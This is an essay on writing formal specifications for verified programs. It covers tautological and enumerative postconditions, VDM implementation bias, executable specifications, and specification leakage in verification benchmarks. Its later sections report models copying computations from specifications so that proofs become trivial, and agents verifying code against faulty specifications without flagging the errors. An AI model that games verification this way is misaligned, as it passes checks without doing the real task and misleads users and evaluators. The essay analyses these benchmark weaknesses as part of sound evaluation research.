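A postcondition that used the counters would be tautological. To check it, a reader would have to work out why the doubling is right, which is the hard part of the problem. The version that goes through all subsets is much easier to check, but the reader still has to make sure that no candidate is missing. A missing candidate matters most when the program has to find a best one. If a specification for the longest subsequence of some kind left the whole list out of its candidates, and the code did the same, the proof would succeed and the answer could be too short. Wang and colleagues report that judges with only two verdicts classify enumerative specifications poorly.

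The judge is not shown the code, so it can class a specification as tautological even when the specification doesn't restate the code. For example, it would reject `r == InsertionSort(s)` even if the code used merge sort, and in that case a proof would be real evidence that the code sorts correctly. This design also lets the judge assess a specification before any code exists. When it finds a specification enumerative or tautological, it must also describe a declarative alternative in at most three sentences, to guide the model that repairs the specification.

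The accuracy of these verdicts is less clear. The expert who reviewed the 300 test problems looked for missing conditions and for postconditions that rejected correct outputs. The review rubric did not cover whether a postcondition solved the problem, so the review does not measure the judge's accuracy on that point.

Some problem statements prescribe a computation, and a judge that objected to every computation would reject correct specifications for them. Wang and colleagues therefore had a model classify each problem three times when they built the dataset, and exempted those that most of the votes put in this group.

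### Hiding the right-hand side

The judge can reject a specification only after a model has written it, so Wang and colleagues also try to prevent tautological specifications through their instructions to the model that plans the postcondition. This planner must write two statements in ordinary language, one about what kind of object the result must be and one about what distinguishes the correct object from others of that kind. For sorting, the result must be a rearrangement of s, and no number in it may be larger than a later one. For a shortest path, the result must be the length of some path, and no path may be shorter. The planner must also make clear whether the second statement covers every candidate, because a claim about only the path already found would not show that it is the shortest.

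An abstract specification may state relations that constrain the result, but it may not set the result equal to an expression that computes it. To check this, the planner hides that expression and considers whether a correct result is still recognisable. Hiding `InsertionSort(s)` in `r == InsertionSort(s)` leaves nothing that distinguishes a sorted list from any other. The planner's two statements about sorting contain no such expression.

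This check needs judgment. The step relation passes it if the planner looks only for equations, because `SortStep(s, r)` has no right side. Hiding the definition of `SortStep` instead would make the check too strict, because the properties would be just as unrecognisable without the definition of `Sorted`. The postcondition for counting subsequences also ends with an equation, between the result and the size of C modulo 10^9 + 7. Hiding the size of C leaves a full description of the objects to count, but not the instruction to count them. AuXSpec covers this case separately in the prompt for its own models, which instructs them to specify a count as the size of the set of objects with the required property.

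The instructions for writing the Lean version recommend `IsLeast S result` over `result = sInf S`, where S is a set of candidate values, such as the numbers of coins that can make up a given amount. `IsLeast S result` means that the result belongs to S and that no member of S is smaller. `sInf S` is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of S. For a non-empty set of natural numbers, the two specifications accept the same value.

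The specifications `result = sInf S` and `IsLeast S result` differ when S is empty. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, and Lean's mathematical library defines `sInf` of the empty set of natural numbers as 0. Suppose the only coins are worth 5 and 10 and the amount is 3, so that S is empty. Then `result = sInf S` accepts 0, meaning that no coins are needed, while `IsLeast S result` is false for every number, so no program can satisfy it. The author has to notice this case and either exclude it in the precondition or specify what the program should return. The planner's instructions warn against several other operations that return a default value, including subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0.

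The specification `result = sInf S` does not restate the code in the usual sense, because `sInf` does not describe a search and S may be entirely abstract. It still has the form the planner is told to avoid, and the empty set is another reason to avoid it.

### Implementation bias

The Vienna Development Method (VDM), a formal method for specifying and developing software, makes a related distinction that is much older than language models. It separates an implicit specification, which describes what a program must do and avoids describing how as far as possible, from a direct definition, which gives a rule for computing the result. Cliff Jones, one of VDM's main developers, recounts in *The Transition from VDL to VDM* how the method grew out of work at the IBM Laboratory Vienna. He also proposed a formal test for specifications that contain too much of an implementation.

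In *Systematic Software Development Using VDM*, Jones illustrates this fault, implementation bias, with a queue. The obvious specification represents the queue as a list. Adding an item puts it at the end, and removing one takes it from the front and returns it. A second specification keeps every item ever added and a count of how many have left. Both return the same results for every sequence of operations, but Jones accepts only the list as a good specification.

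By Jones's definition, a specification is biased if it has two different states that no sequence of the available operations can distinguish. The second specification has two such states. If a user adds a, b and c and then removes one item, it stores the list [a, b, c] and the count 1. If the user adds only b and c, it stores [b, c] and the count 0. The queue contains b and c in both cases, and no later operation can show whether a was ever added.

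The bias makes some correct programs harder to verify. A VDM proof normally uses a retrieve function, which maps each state of the implementation to the state of the specification that it represents. An implementation that discards removed items cannot recover them, so no such function exists for the specification that keeps them all. Jones gives a more general rule that handles this case by replacing the function with a relation, but the proofs are usually harder. Similarly, when the specification is `r == InsertionSort(s)`, the merge-sort programmer can still verify her code but has to reason about details that the user never asked for.

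Whether a specification is biased depends on the operations. If removing an item no longer returned it, even the plain list would be biased, because nobody could observe which items were waiting. The length of the queue would be enough. Without any removal operation, a single true-or-false value would do.

The formal test doesn't distinguish between the four specifications of sorting, because it compares hidden states and a sorting function has none. Jones leaves bias in functions as an open-ended exercise about rational numbers represented as pairs of integers, where 1/2 and 2/4 are different pairs for the same number.

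Straub and Zelkowitz, in *On the Nature of Bias and Defects in the Software Specification Process*, define implementation bias more broadly, as an arbitrary constraint on the possible solutions. On integers, the equation with `InsertionSort` adds no constraint on the output. But suppose the program sorts customer records by age. A version of `InsertionSort` that compares only ages keeps customers of the same age in their original order, so the equation would reject any program that arranged them differently. The matching version of the properties would accept both arrangements. If the user doesn't care about the order of customers of the same age, the equation requires something that only reflects how the algorithm happens to work. Trying a specification on data with ties is therefore an easy way to expose some restatements.

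Jones reports that very few VDM specifications turned out to be biased when people applied the test, and doesn't expect developers to carry it out formally in normal practice. Jones also defends some biased specifications, partly because the full set of operations may not be known yet, and a state that fits the current ones too tightly can make it very difficult to add others later.

Another of Jones's examples is a program that reports the average and standard deviation of the numbers it has received. The obvious specification stores all the numbers and applies the two definitions. It is biased, because different collections can have the same size, average and standard deviation, and no operation can tell them apart. An unbiased specification could store only the count, the sum and the sum of the squares, but an efficient program might do the calculation the same way. A reader could check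 the biased specification against the textbook definitions, but would need some algebra to see that the three totals are enough.

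## When should a specification compute the answer?

Jones's specification for averages and standard deviations computes its answer, yet Jones also helped write the best-known argument against requiring specifications to run. In *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, Hayes and Jones (1989) warn against restricting a specification language so that a computer can execute everything written in it. Norbert Fuchs, a computer scientist at the University of Zurich, replied three years later. An executable specification, now often called a computable specification, is one that a computer can run or evaluate directly.

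### The debate over executable specifications

*Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (Fuchs, 1992) summarises Hayes and Jones's case against requiring specifications to be executable. A language in which everything must run can express less, and its specifications fill up with algorithmic detail. Running a specification tests it only on individual inputs, while a proof about it covers all of them. An executable specification can tempt programmers to copy its structure, and it can fix one result where the user would accept several. Verifying code against a second program, with its own data structures, is also harder than verifying it against an abstract specification.

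Fuchs thinks critics of executable specifications worry about the wrong problem. In his view, the most serious fault of software is that it doesn't do what users want, and no formal method can check a specification against an informal requirement. People have to convince themselves that the specification is right by reading it, reasoning about it and running it, and he sees no reason to give up running it. Users who can't read formal notation can still try a specification that runs, and mistakes they find before anyone writes the program take little work to fix.

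Fuchs argues that a specification can run without containing an algorithm. In a logic programming language, a specification can state relations between inputs and outputs, and the computer searches for values that satisfy them. One of Hayes and Jones's examples defines the greatest common divisor of I and J as a number D that divides both, such that no larger number divides both. They say that this definition doesn't lead directly to a program, and that making it run would complicate it. Fuchs keeps both conditions and adds only a limit on the search. No divisor of I is larger than I, so the computer needs to try only the numbers up to I. For 12 and 18, it tries the numbers up to 12, finds that 1, 2, 3 and 6 divide both, and returns 6. Euclid's algorithm would divide 18 by 12 and then 12 by the remainder, 6, but the specification doesn't include these steps.

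The limit is a small addition, but it can introduce errors. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of 0 and 5 is 5. But if I is 0, the search stops at 0 and finds nothing. Hayes and Jones doubt that a suitable limit is always easy to find, and Fuchs replies that an educated guess can always make the search stop. A guess would be risky for this definition. With a limit of 4, the search for 12 and 18 would return 3, because it would never reach 6.

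Fuchs treats sorting the same way, specifying that Y must be an ordered permutation of X. This resembles the abstract specification of `Sort`, but it runs like the one with the candidate list because the language generates rearrangements and tests each one. Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 rearrangements, and Fuchs accepts that such searches can be very slow. He suggests testing the first two elements before generating the rest, so that the computer can abandon most rearrangements early.

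Relations also let him answer Hayes and Jones's objection about fixing one result. When the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) are sorted by number, his specification returns both acceptable orders. A Dafny function must return a single value for each input, so the objection still applies to a specification that requires the output to equal a sorting function's result, as in the example of customers sorted by age. It also applies to tests that compare an output with one expected answer. For this reason, Wang and colleagues admitted only training problems with a single accepted answer and rejected 184 Codeforces problems that had several.

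The two sides disagree most about definitions that don't show how to find what they define. Hayes and Jones define r₁ as an approximate square root of x if some real number r satisfies r² = x and |r₁ − r| < 0.01. Fuchs objects that this gives no way to calculate r₁ or even to test a proposed value, and he wants every specification to show how to construct what it describes. Testing doesn't require a construction, because when r₁ is at least 0.01, the definition is equivalent to (r₁ − 0.01)² < x < (r₁ + 0.01)², which a computer can evaluate without finding r. A programmer can keep the original definition, test with the inequalities and prove once that the two are equivalent.

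AuXSpec takes this approach by pairing declarative postconditions with executable ones. Test cases run against the executable version, and a proof of equivalence extends the results to the declarative one. Attempts to prove equivalence also exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the LLM judges. In 19 of the 31, the error was in the declarative version, which the tests never run.

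Better tools have weakened the practical objection to running abstract specifications. *agile specifications* (2009) discusses interpreters for programs that mix ordinary code with specifications in first-order logic. It attributes to Hayes and Jones the view that executing declarative specifications is infeasible, but suggests that twenty years of advances may have made it possible. Their warning about restricting the language, however, doesn't depend on how fast a computer can search. A language may allow some specifications to run without requiring all of them to.

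Fuchs concedes that running a specification does little to help verify the code against it. He prefers to turn the specification into an efficient program through steps that each preserve its meaning, which would make separate verification unnecessary. He also argues, and Hayes and Jones could agree, that a specification can't be more abstract than the requirement, so if the user requires a particular algorithm, the specification must contain it.

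### Requirements that are algorithms

One HumanEval task is to compute the MD5 hash of a string, and the only practical way to specify the result is to give the steps. MD5 turns a text of any length into a 128-bit value, called a hash, by padding the text, splitting it into blocks and putting each block through 64 steps of additions, rotations and bitwise operations. A specification could state that the same text always gives the same hash, but this is also true of countless other functions, and no known short list of such properties determines the right 128 bits.

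Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted 161 of HumanEval's 164 tasks to Lean for *CLEVER*, but left out the MD5 task. They wanted specifications that did not reveal the implementation, and a specification of MD5 would have to describe the exact computation. They also found no popular Lean hashing library that could supply a definition. They describe a way to rewrite a computable definition as a non-computable one, which could be applied to MD5. The result would resemble the step relation for insertion sort, because it would contain the same steps as the computable definition in a different notation.

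A proof against a specification of MD5 can still be valuable. For a requirement like MD5, where the specification came from matters more than whether it looks like the code. Suppose one programmer transcribes the steps from the published standard and another writes an optimised version for a particular processor. A proof that the two agree rules out mistakes in the optimisation. Someone can check the transcription separately by comparing it with the standard and running it on the short texts for which the standard gives the expected hashes. If the programmer instead copied the specification from the optimised code, the text might look much the same, but any departure from the standard in the code would also be in the specification.

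Many ordinary requirements also prescribe a calculation, such as the rounding rules for a payroll or the order in which a shop applies discounts. Programming exercises often do too, by telling the reader to repeat some operation until nothing changes. Wang and colleagues use a classifier with a majority vote to exempt such problems from AuXSpec's judge. The judge misses a restatement if the classifier wrongly exempts a problem, and rejects a correct specification if the classifier fails to exempt one it should. The vote reduces random errors, but it won't help if the classifier consistently misclassifies a certain kind of problem.

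The line between prescribing a computation and merely describing one isn't always clear. An exercise might read: "Replace the larger of two positive numbers with their difference until the two are equal, then return that number." The result is the greatest common divisor, so an abstract specification exists, and proving the procedure against it would show why the procedure works. But a specification that carries out the subtractions is easier to compare with the exercise, and anyone who replaced it with the definition of the greatest common divisor would first have to prove that the two agree. That proof would be worth having if the person who wrote the exercise
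described the subtractions only because she knew no other way to get the answer.

### A slow function for a fast program

A specification that computes the answer can also help when the requirement is not an algorithm, provided its method is much simpler than the code's. For example, in Wang and colleagues' problem of counting subsequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, the executable postcondition tests every subset of the positions, while the program keeps three counters.

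Call the counters a (for subsequences of 0s), b (0s followed by 1s) and c (all three digits in order). For the list [0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2], the counters change as follows:

| Number read | Update | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a becomes 2a + 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | b becomes 2b + a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | c becomes 2c + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | a becomes 2a + 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | b becomes 2b + a | 3 | 5 | 1 |
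| 2 | c becomes 2c + b | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The executable version tests all 64 subsets of the six positions and also finds 7.

To prove the program correct for every list, the programmer has to explain the updates. Suppose the counters are right so far and the next number is 2. The complete subsequences that leave out the new 2 are the c already counted. Those that include it come from adding it to one of those c subsequences, or to one of the b subsequences that have 0s and 1s but no 2 yet, so c becomes 2c + b. If the next number is 1, the same reasoning shows that b becomes 2b + a. If it is 0, a becomes 2a + 1, where the extra 1 counts the subsequence consisting of the new 0 alone.

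A postcondition that used the three counters would not require this argument, because the verifier would only have to match 2c + b in the specification with 2c + b in the code. If the programmer had forgotten the doubling in both places, the verifier would match c + b with c + b just as easily, and the program would return 6 for this list. The proof of that program would fail if the postcondition used the count over all subsets.

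The slow version is also easier to test for a misread requirement. Somebody might think the program should count different sequences of digits rather than different sets of positions. For [0, 1, 2, 2] there are two sequences, 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 2, but three sets of positions, so a test with the expected answer 3 exposes the mistake. Wang and colleagues take their expected answers from reference solutions that don't depend on the specification. Going through all subsets is practical only for short lists, since every extra number doubles the work. Once the slow version has passed its tests on short lists, the proof shows that the program also agrees with it on long ones.

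Dafny has a feature for this arrangement, called function-by-method. The programmer defines a function with a simple expression and then gives a method that computes the same value efficiently:

```dafny
function Fib(n: nat): nat
{
  if n < 2 then n else Fib(n-2) + Fib(n-1)
} by method {
  var a, b := 0, 1;
  for i := 0 to n
    invariant a == Fib(i) && b == Fib(i+1)
  {
    a, b := b, a + b;
  }
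  return a;
}
```

In a Dafny `function by method`, proofs use the expression in the first pair of braces, and the compiled program runs the method body in the second. Dafny adds the postcondition that the method returns the function's value, and rejects the method unless it can prove that they match. If the expression defines Fibonacci numbers recursively and the method uses a loop, computing `Fib(50)` from the expression would take about 40 billion calls, while the loop makes 50 passes. Dafny does not check that the expression is simpler than the method, so a programmer could put the same algorithm in both, which would make the proof easy.

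Verus's `exec_spec` macros do the reverse of `dual_spec`, which makes a specification from code. The programmer writes specification functions in a restricted part of the language, and the macro generates executable versions. `exec_spec_verified` also generates proofs that the two versions agree, while `exec_spec_unverified` leaves these out and supports more of the language. The generated functions are useful for trying a specification on examples. They could also serve as the program if they are fast enough, but the program would then come from the specification, so only a reader or a test could catch a mistake in the specification.

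### Is a sufficiently detailed specification just code?

Some programmers doubt that writing specifications instead of code has much benefit. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in the Haskell for all blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that if a document given to a coding agent is precise enough to reliably produce a working program, it must turn into code or something that strongly resembles it.

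The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents, which comes with a specification that users can ask an agent to implement in any language. Gonzalez found that the specification lists database fields, gives a formula for the delay between retries and includes long passages of pseudocode. It is about a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification. The result had several bugs, and even after Claude fixed them, the program made no progress on a sample task, which was to create an empty repository. Gonzalez also cites YAML, a widely used data format. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a test suite, yet most implementations don't fully conform to it.

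This is reasonable evidence that writing a detailed document saves less work than its advocates hope. However, one attempt with one agent is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail, and both documents are mostly prose, which no verifier can compare with a program. The example also doesn't show that precision requires an algorithm. A specification for factoring n might require two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is n. That specification is precise, and a computer can check any proposed answer with one multiplication, but it gives no method for finding the numbers.

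*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a reply to the comic strip that Gonzalez's post expands on, defines a specification by the set of programs that satisfy it. Code is one program in that set, so a specification differs from code whenever more than one program satisfies it. Suppose someone asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. The request leaves open whether the tool is a website or a command-line script, and whether it multiplies by 1.6 or 1.609. If they would be happy with any reasonable choice, the request is detailed enough. Otherwise, they need to add detail only until they would be happy with any program that fits the request.

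This definition answers the literal claim, but it doesn't separate abstract specifications from restatements. Many programs, including merge sort, satisfy `r == InsertionSort(s)`, so by this definition the equation is a specification and not code. But a reader still has to understand insertion sort to judge the equation. Gonzalez complains about that kind of effort, and the complaint is fair for restatements.

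Pavel Panchekha, who works on formal specifications for web page layout, notes that most programs have many specifications at different levels. Symphony's users may need a particular formula for retry delays, in which case the specification should contain it. They might also require that no two agents ever work on the same task, which can be specified without an algorithm.

### Production code as the specification

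*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) studies the payment software that Dubray built for his own restaurant. The software has to keep a cash register, a card terminal and a payment processor in agreement when customers, staff and network failures can interrupt one another. Dubray gave language models about 3,000 lines of the source and asked them to derive the rules for moving the payment process from one state to the next. The models wrote the rules in three forms: a plain JavaScript function, JavaScript that follows a design pattern called SAM, and TLA+, a formal specification language.

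Seven models wrote five specifications in each form, and Dubray compared the specifications' predictions with 101 state changes recorded while the real code ran. Claude Fable 5's specifications predicted every change in every form. With the plain function, Claude Opus 4.8's also predicted every change, and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 95.8%. With the SAM pattern, most of Haiku's rules were right, but it scored zero because it connected the actions incorrectly and none of them ran. Dubray concludes that the structure the models had to follow mattered more than the choice between JavaScript and TLA+.

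These results suggest that ordinary code can express a specification precisely. But the scores measure agreement with the existing program, including its mistakes. After Dubray prepared a patch for the payment code, Fable and Opus derived ten new specifications from the patched source, and all ten matched the patched program's behaviour on every recorded change. A specification derived this way reflects whichever version of the code it came from, so it can't show which version is right.

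Dubray found most of the mistakes with a different method. He used a hand-built TLA+ model that follows the code closely and cites its source lines, and checked it against separate conditions on the outcome. One condition rules out any state in which the processor has charged the customer, the register shows the payment as declined or cancelled, and the system has neither a record of the payment nor a note from which to recover it. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a model, found a violation in seven steps. A member of staff cancels while the request to create a charge is still on its way to the processor, the processor then creates the charge, and the customer can still pay by tapping a card. In total, the audit found seven gaps in how the software handles failures, and Dubray reproduced three of them by running the unmodified code. The TLA+ model restates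 the code, but this did no harm because Dubray checked the model against separate conditions instead of treating it as the standard.

Even this audit missed a mistake about the payment processor. The recordings came from an emulator, a program that imitates the processor's responses, which the same person and models had developed along with the payment code. When the register sends a request twice, the code looks for the existing payment's identifier in a certain field of the error message, and the emulator puts it there. Dubray sent a duplicate request to the processor's real test service and found that the field doesn't exist, so the code's procedure for recovering from duplicate requests could never run against that service. The recordings couldn't reveal the mistake because the code and the emulator were based on the same misreading. The test covered one version of the service and didn't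 use a physical card terminal, but it shows that the emulator was wrong about this response.

### Judging a specification that computes

A specification that computes the answer is informative to the extent that it is simpler than the code and readers can check it against the requirement independently of the code. Being shorter is not enough to make it simpler; it must also avoid the reasoning that makes the code hard to trust. The table applies both conditions to several examples.

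| Specification | Code | Simpler than the code? | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| count over all subsets | loop with three counters | yes | count short lists by hand |
| recursive `Fib` | loop that carries two numbers | yes | compare with the textbook definition |
| MD5 steps from the standard | optimised MD5 | usually | compare with the standard and its test values |
| `60 * h` for hours to minutes | the same expression | no | read it |
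| three counters | loop with three counters | no | work out why each update is right |

A proof that code meets the specification `60 * h` establishes almost nothing, but readers don't need the proof because they can see that the expression is right. The specification with three counters is the kind to avoid. If the programmer justifies `2c + b` in a lemma, the lemma has to state what the counters count, and that statement is a better postcondition than the counters.

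## What happens when models can copy the code from the specification?

When a model has to write code for a given specification, the specification may already contain a computation of the answer. This is called specification leakage. The model can copy most of the program from the specification, and the copied code then verifies with almost no proof because it matches the specification.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" more narrowly than Tan does, for tasks in which a model gets a formal specification and must produce the code and the proof. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They criticize earlier benchmarks partly because a specification sometimes "directly repeats an implementation of the algorithm". They normally gave the models no plain-language description, and adding one did not significantly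 raise the success rate. Models can evidently do much of this work from the specification alone, though this result doesn't show whether they copy code from it or work out their own solutions.

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) reports that leakage is common in Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems. In an example from the paper's own experiments, the program must count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold. The postcondition computes this count with a fold, an operation that goes through the array and updates a running value, and requires the program's result to equal the fold's value. It does this by subtracting each from the other and requiring both differences to be 0. One difference wouldn't be enough, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0.

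The model wrote a program that runs the same fold as the postcondition and returns its value, so the proof only has to show that a value equals itself. Writing this program did not require understanding what the fold counts, so the model would have copied a mistake in the postcondition too.

Copying does little harm to a user who has already checked the specification against the requirement. She gets a program that meets the specification she checked, although it may be slow. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, a post by the company behind the AI prover Aristotle, prints a Verina postcondition for the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The postcondition builds every subsequence, keeps the increasing ones, and requires the result to be the length of the longest. A program copied from it would be correct but slow, because a list of 30 numbers has more than a billion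 subsequences. Copying does more harm in a benchmark, where success is supposed to show that a model can write and verify code.

A specification can also include a computation without giving the model code it can copy as the answer. In one of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks, the program must add two binary numbers, each given as a list of bits with the lowest bit first. The specification defines a function that converts a list of bits to a number, and requires the converted result to equal the sum of the converted inputs. For [1, 1] and [1], which represent 3 and 1, the result must convert to 4, so [0, 0, 1] is correct. The program has to output bits, but the function only converts bits to numbers, so the model still has to write the opposite conversion or add the bits with carries.

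### Hiding the computation

CLEVER tries to prevent copying with non-computable specifications, which Lean cannot run. Thakur and colleagues wrote all 161 by hand, using quantifiers and logical connectives instead of functions that return the answer. Each took about 25 minutes on average to write, plus 15 minutes for a colleague to review.

One example is the Fibonacci sequence. A computable specification gives the first two values and defines each later value as the sum of the two before it. A model can paste this definition into the program. The non-computable version instead defines a relation between a position and a value. The Lean code below uses that relation but shortens the original names, so `FibRel n r` means that r is the Fibonacci number at position n. A program and its proof follow the definition.

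```lean
inductive FibRel : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : FibRel 0 0
  | one  : FibRel 1 1
  | next (n a b : Nat) :
      FibRel n a → FibRel (n + 1) b → FibRel (n + 2) (a + b)

def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | 1     => 1
  | n + 2 => fib n + fib (n + 1)

theorem fib_correct : ∀ n, FibRel n (fib n)
  | 0     => .zero
  | 1     => .one
  | n + 2 => .next n (fib n) (fib (n + 1)) (fib_correct n) (fib_correct (n + 1))
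```

Lean can't run `FibRel`, so a model can't use it as the program. But each clause of the relation becomes one case of the function, and each case of the proof applies the matching clause. Gloeckle and colleagues object that the relation still reveals the recursion and that recovering the function from it is straightforward. The recursion is also the textbook definition of the sequence, so a specification that hid it would be harder to compare with the requirement.

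Hiding the computation has a similar drawback in CLEVER's simplest problem, adding two integers x and y. The specification requires result − x − y = 0, so a model can't copy the sum directly but can recover it with one step of algebra. The equation is no more abstract than result = x + y, and a reader has to do the same algebra to check it.

### Four implications that allow "false"

Thakur and colleagues illustrate leakage with a problem about a list q and a number w. The program must return true if q is a palindrome (reads the same in both directions) and its numbers add up to at most w, and false otherwise. In the computable specification, the result is true if and only if both conditions hold. GPT-4o copied the two conditions into its program, and the proof was trivial.

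The non-computable specification replaces the "if and only if" with four implications:

- If the result is true, q is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If q is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is not at most w, the result is false.

The third implication is the contrapositive of the first, and the fourth is the contrapositive of the second. A contrapositive is logically equivalent to the original, so the list contains only two different statements. Both limit when the program may return true, but neither requires it to, so a program that always returns false meets the specification.

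| q and w | Right answer | Allowed by the four implications | Allowed by "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 2, 3] and 9 | true | true or false | true |
| [3, 2, 3] and 1 | false | false | false |
| [1, 2] and 5 | false | false | false |

A program with a more ordinary mistake would also satisfy the four implications. If a programmer tested whether the sum is less than w, instead of at most w, the program would return false for [3, 2, 3] and 8, when the correct answer is true.

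This is a fault in the benchmark, not a misprint in the paper. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited every problem in CLEVER and reported that a program that always returns false satisfies this problem's specification. They found a similar fault in another problem, where a program that always answers "YES" satisfies the specification.

In the paper's example, GPT-4o wrote a sensible program for the four implications but failed to prove it correct. Thakur and colleagues present this as a sign that non-computable specifications make models reason. A program that always returns false would have been easy to prove correct, since every implication would then have a false premise or a true conclusion.

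The missing implication is that the result is true if q is a palindrome and the sum is at most w. Adding it repairs the specification but also makes it equivalent to the computable version. Even without it, a model can find both conditions in the list, and the program that GPT-4o copied from the computable version satisfies all four implications.

It is hard to see how a faithful specification could avoid giving away the code here. The user asked whether two conditions hold, so the specification has to state them, and a computer can test both. The "if and only if" version is the easiest to copy, but it is also the better specification for this problem because it is abstract: it defines a correct answer in the terms of the requirement, and a reader can check it at a glance.

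### Errors in half of CLEVER's specifications

Sosso and colleagues used three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. In CLEVER's first stage, a model writes a specification from a description in ordinary language, without seeing the benchmark's reference specification, and then has to prove that the two are equivalent. When an agent reported that this was impossible, it had to identify which specification was wrong, or classify both as reasonable readings, and support its claim with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers inspected Claude's findings and sent them to the CLEVER team.

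Of the 161 reference specifications in CLEVER, 80 were found to be arguably erroneous. The benchmark's developers reviewed and accepted every finding and are correcting the benchmark.

Of the 80 specifications, 48 express the condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common error, in 15 problems, is putting a condition in the wrong logical position. For example, one specification asserts that a divisor p is positive when it should assume this, so no program can satisfy the specification when p is 0. The palindrome problem is also in this group. Another 12 problems have missing parentheses that change how Lean reads the formula. In 21 problems, the specification misstates the task. One selects the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest, and another describes decrypting a text that the program is supposed to encrypt.

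The audit doesn't show that making the specifications non-computable caused these errors, because it has no computable specifications of the same problems for comparison. A computable specification could also mistakenly describe decryption instead of encryption. Formulas with many connectives probably give an author more chances to misplace a parenthesis, but the audit doesn't measure this effect. Verina has errors too, although many of its postconditions compute the answer. When Gloeckle and colleagues let models prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, one model did so for 11 of Verina's 189 problems, and each of the others did so for 12.

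The agents often verified code against CLEVER's faulty specifications without flagging the faults. Counting one problem with a faulty helper function, 81 problems had faults of this kind. Claude produced verified code for 34 of them and blamed the specification at this stage in 44. Sosso and colleagues explain that a model can see the specification while it writes the code, so it can satisfy a condition that misstates what the user wants. This happened more often when the fault weakened the specification: Claude verified code for 13 of those 17 problems, compared with 21 of the other 64. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they inferred the effect of each fault from its type. It still fits the palindrome example, where a correct program satisfies the faulty condition because the error only loosens it.

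Writing a second specification from the description exposed more of the errors, but in three cases an agent proved its own specification equivalent to a faulty reference because it had made the same mistake. In one of these cases, the task was to check whether the keys of a dictionary are all in upper case or all in lower case. Both the reference and GPT-5.4's specification treated digits as passing either test. In a later run, GPT-5.4 also received test cases, which exposed the error.

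CLEVER is also much easier for models than it used to be. In the original evaluation, the addition problem was the only one that any system solved end to end, with both a proof of equivalence and verified code. Claude's agent solved 59. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original systems used older models and had ten minutes per problem, while Claude had better tools and up to an hour for each attempt. Defects in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. GPT-5.4 wrote and verified code for 72 of the 78 problems that had a sound reference and no other defect that made verification impossible, so non-computable specifications are no longer enough to stop a strong model.

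### Allowing the leak but restricting the code

Gloeckle and colleagues restrict the program rather than the specification. Their system, WybeCoder, writes imperative code, which updates variables step by step, usually in loops. It uses Velvet, a verification language built inside Lean. The specification may contain a fold, but the program has to do the counting itself.

A Velvet program can call any Lean function, so a model could still wrap a fold in a method and return the result. The rules therefore forbid programs from using functions whose running time grows with the input. Loop invariants may use such functions, because invariants don't run as part of the program. An LLM judge reads each solution and enforces the rules.

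The Dafny method below shows what this requires for the counting problem. `CountFold` does the same work as Verina's fold.

```dafny
function CountFold(s: seq<int>, threshold: int): nat
{
  if |s| == 0 then 0
  else
    CountFold(s[..|s|-1], threshold)
      + (if s[|s|-1] < threshold then 1 else 0)
}

method CountLessThan(s: seq<int>, threshold: int) returns (c: nat)
  ensures c == CountFold(s, threshold)
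{
  c := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |s|
    invariant c == CountFold(s[..i], threshold)
  {
    assert s[..i+1][..i] == s[..i];
    if s[i] < threshold { c := c + 1; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assert s[..i] == s;
}
```

The model now has to write a loop, find the invariant and show that each pass of the loop matches one step of `CountFold`. This is harder than proving that a value equals itself, and can be much harder for a complicated program. WybeCoder verified heapsort, which sorts an array in place, only after the researchers had divided it into three parts and written a specification for each. The parts took more than 350 agents in total.

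But the postcondition still restates the loop, as `MaxScan` did for `Max`. Gloeckle and colleagues say their rule prevents specification leakage. The rule does stop a model from pasting the specification into the program, so the benchmark better tests whether models can write and verify loops, but the specification is still no better at checking that the program does what the user wants.

### What a score on Verina measures

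Before Gloeckle and colleagues added the judge, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of Verina's problems, with 64 attempts at each. With the judge, it solved 51.9%. The researchers reviewed the accepted programs by hand and found them properly imperative.

The difference of 23.2 percentage points may overstate the share of problems that GPT-5 had solved by copying the specification, because the judge also rejects programs that use ready-made library functions, even if the specification doesn't mention them. For example, if an abstract postcondition requires a list with the same numbers in ascending order, a model can call Lean's own `mergeSort` and use library theorems to prove the result correct. Nothing leaked from the specification, but the model hasn't written a sorting algorithm either. Gloeckle and colleagues call this functional leakage, and their figures don't separate it from specification leakage.

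The rule also makes it harder to solve problems without copying. A model that could devise and verify a short recursive function may fail to find the invariant for a loop that does the same thing. But GPT-5 may also have copied the answer to some problems in the first run and then solved them with a loop in the second, and the drop doesn't include those problems. The number of copied solutions could therefore be smaller or larger than the drop suggests. The drop does show that the rules for acceptable code can change a model's score a great deal.

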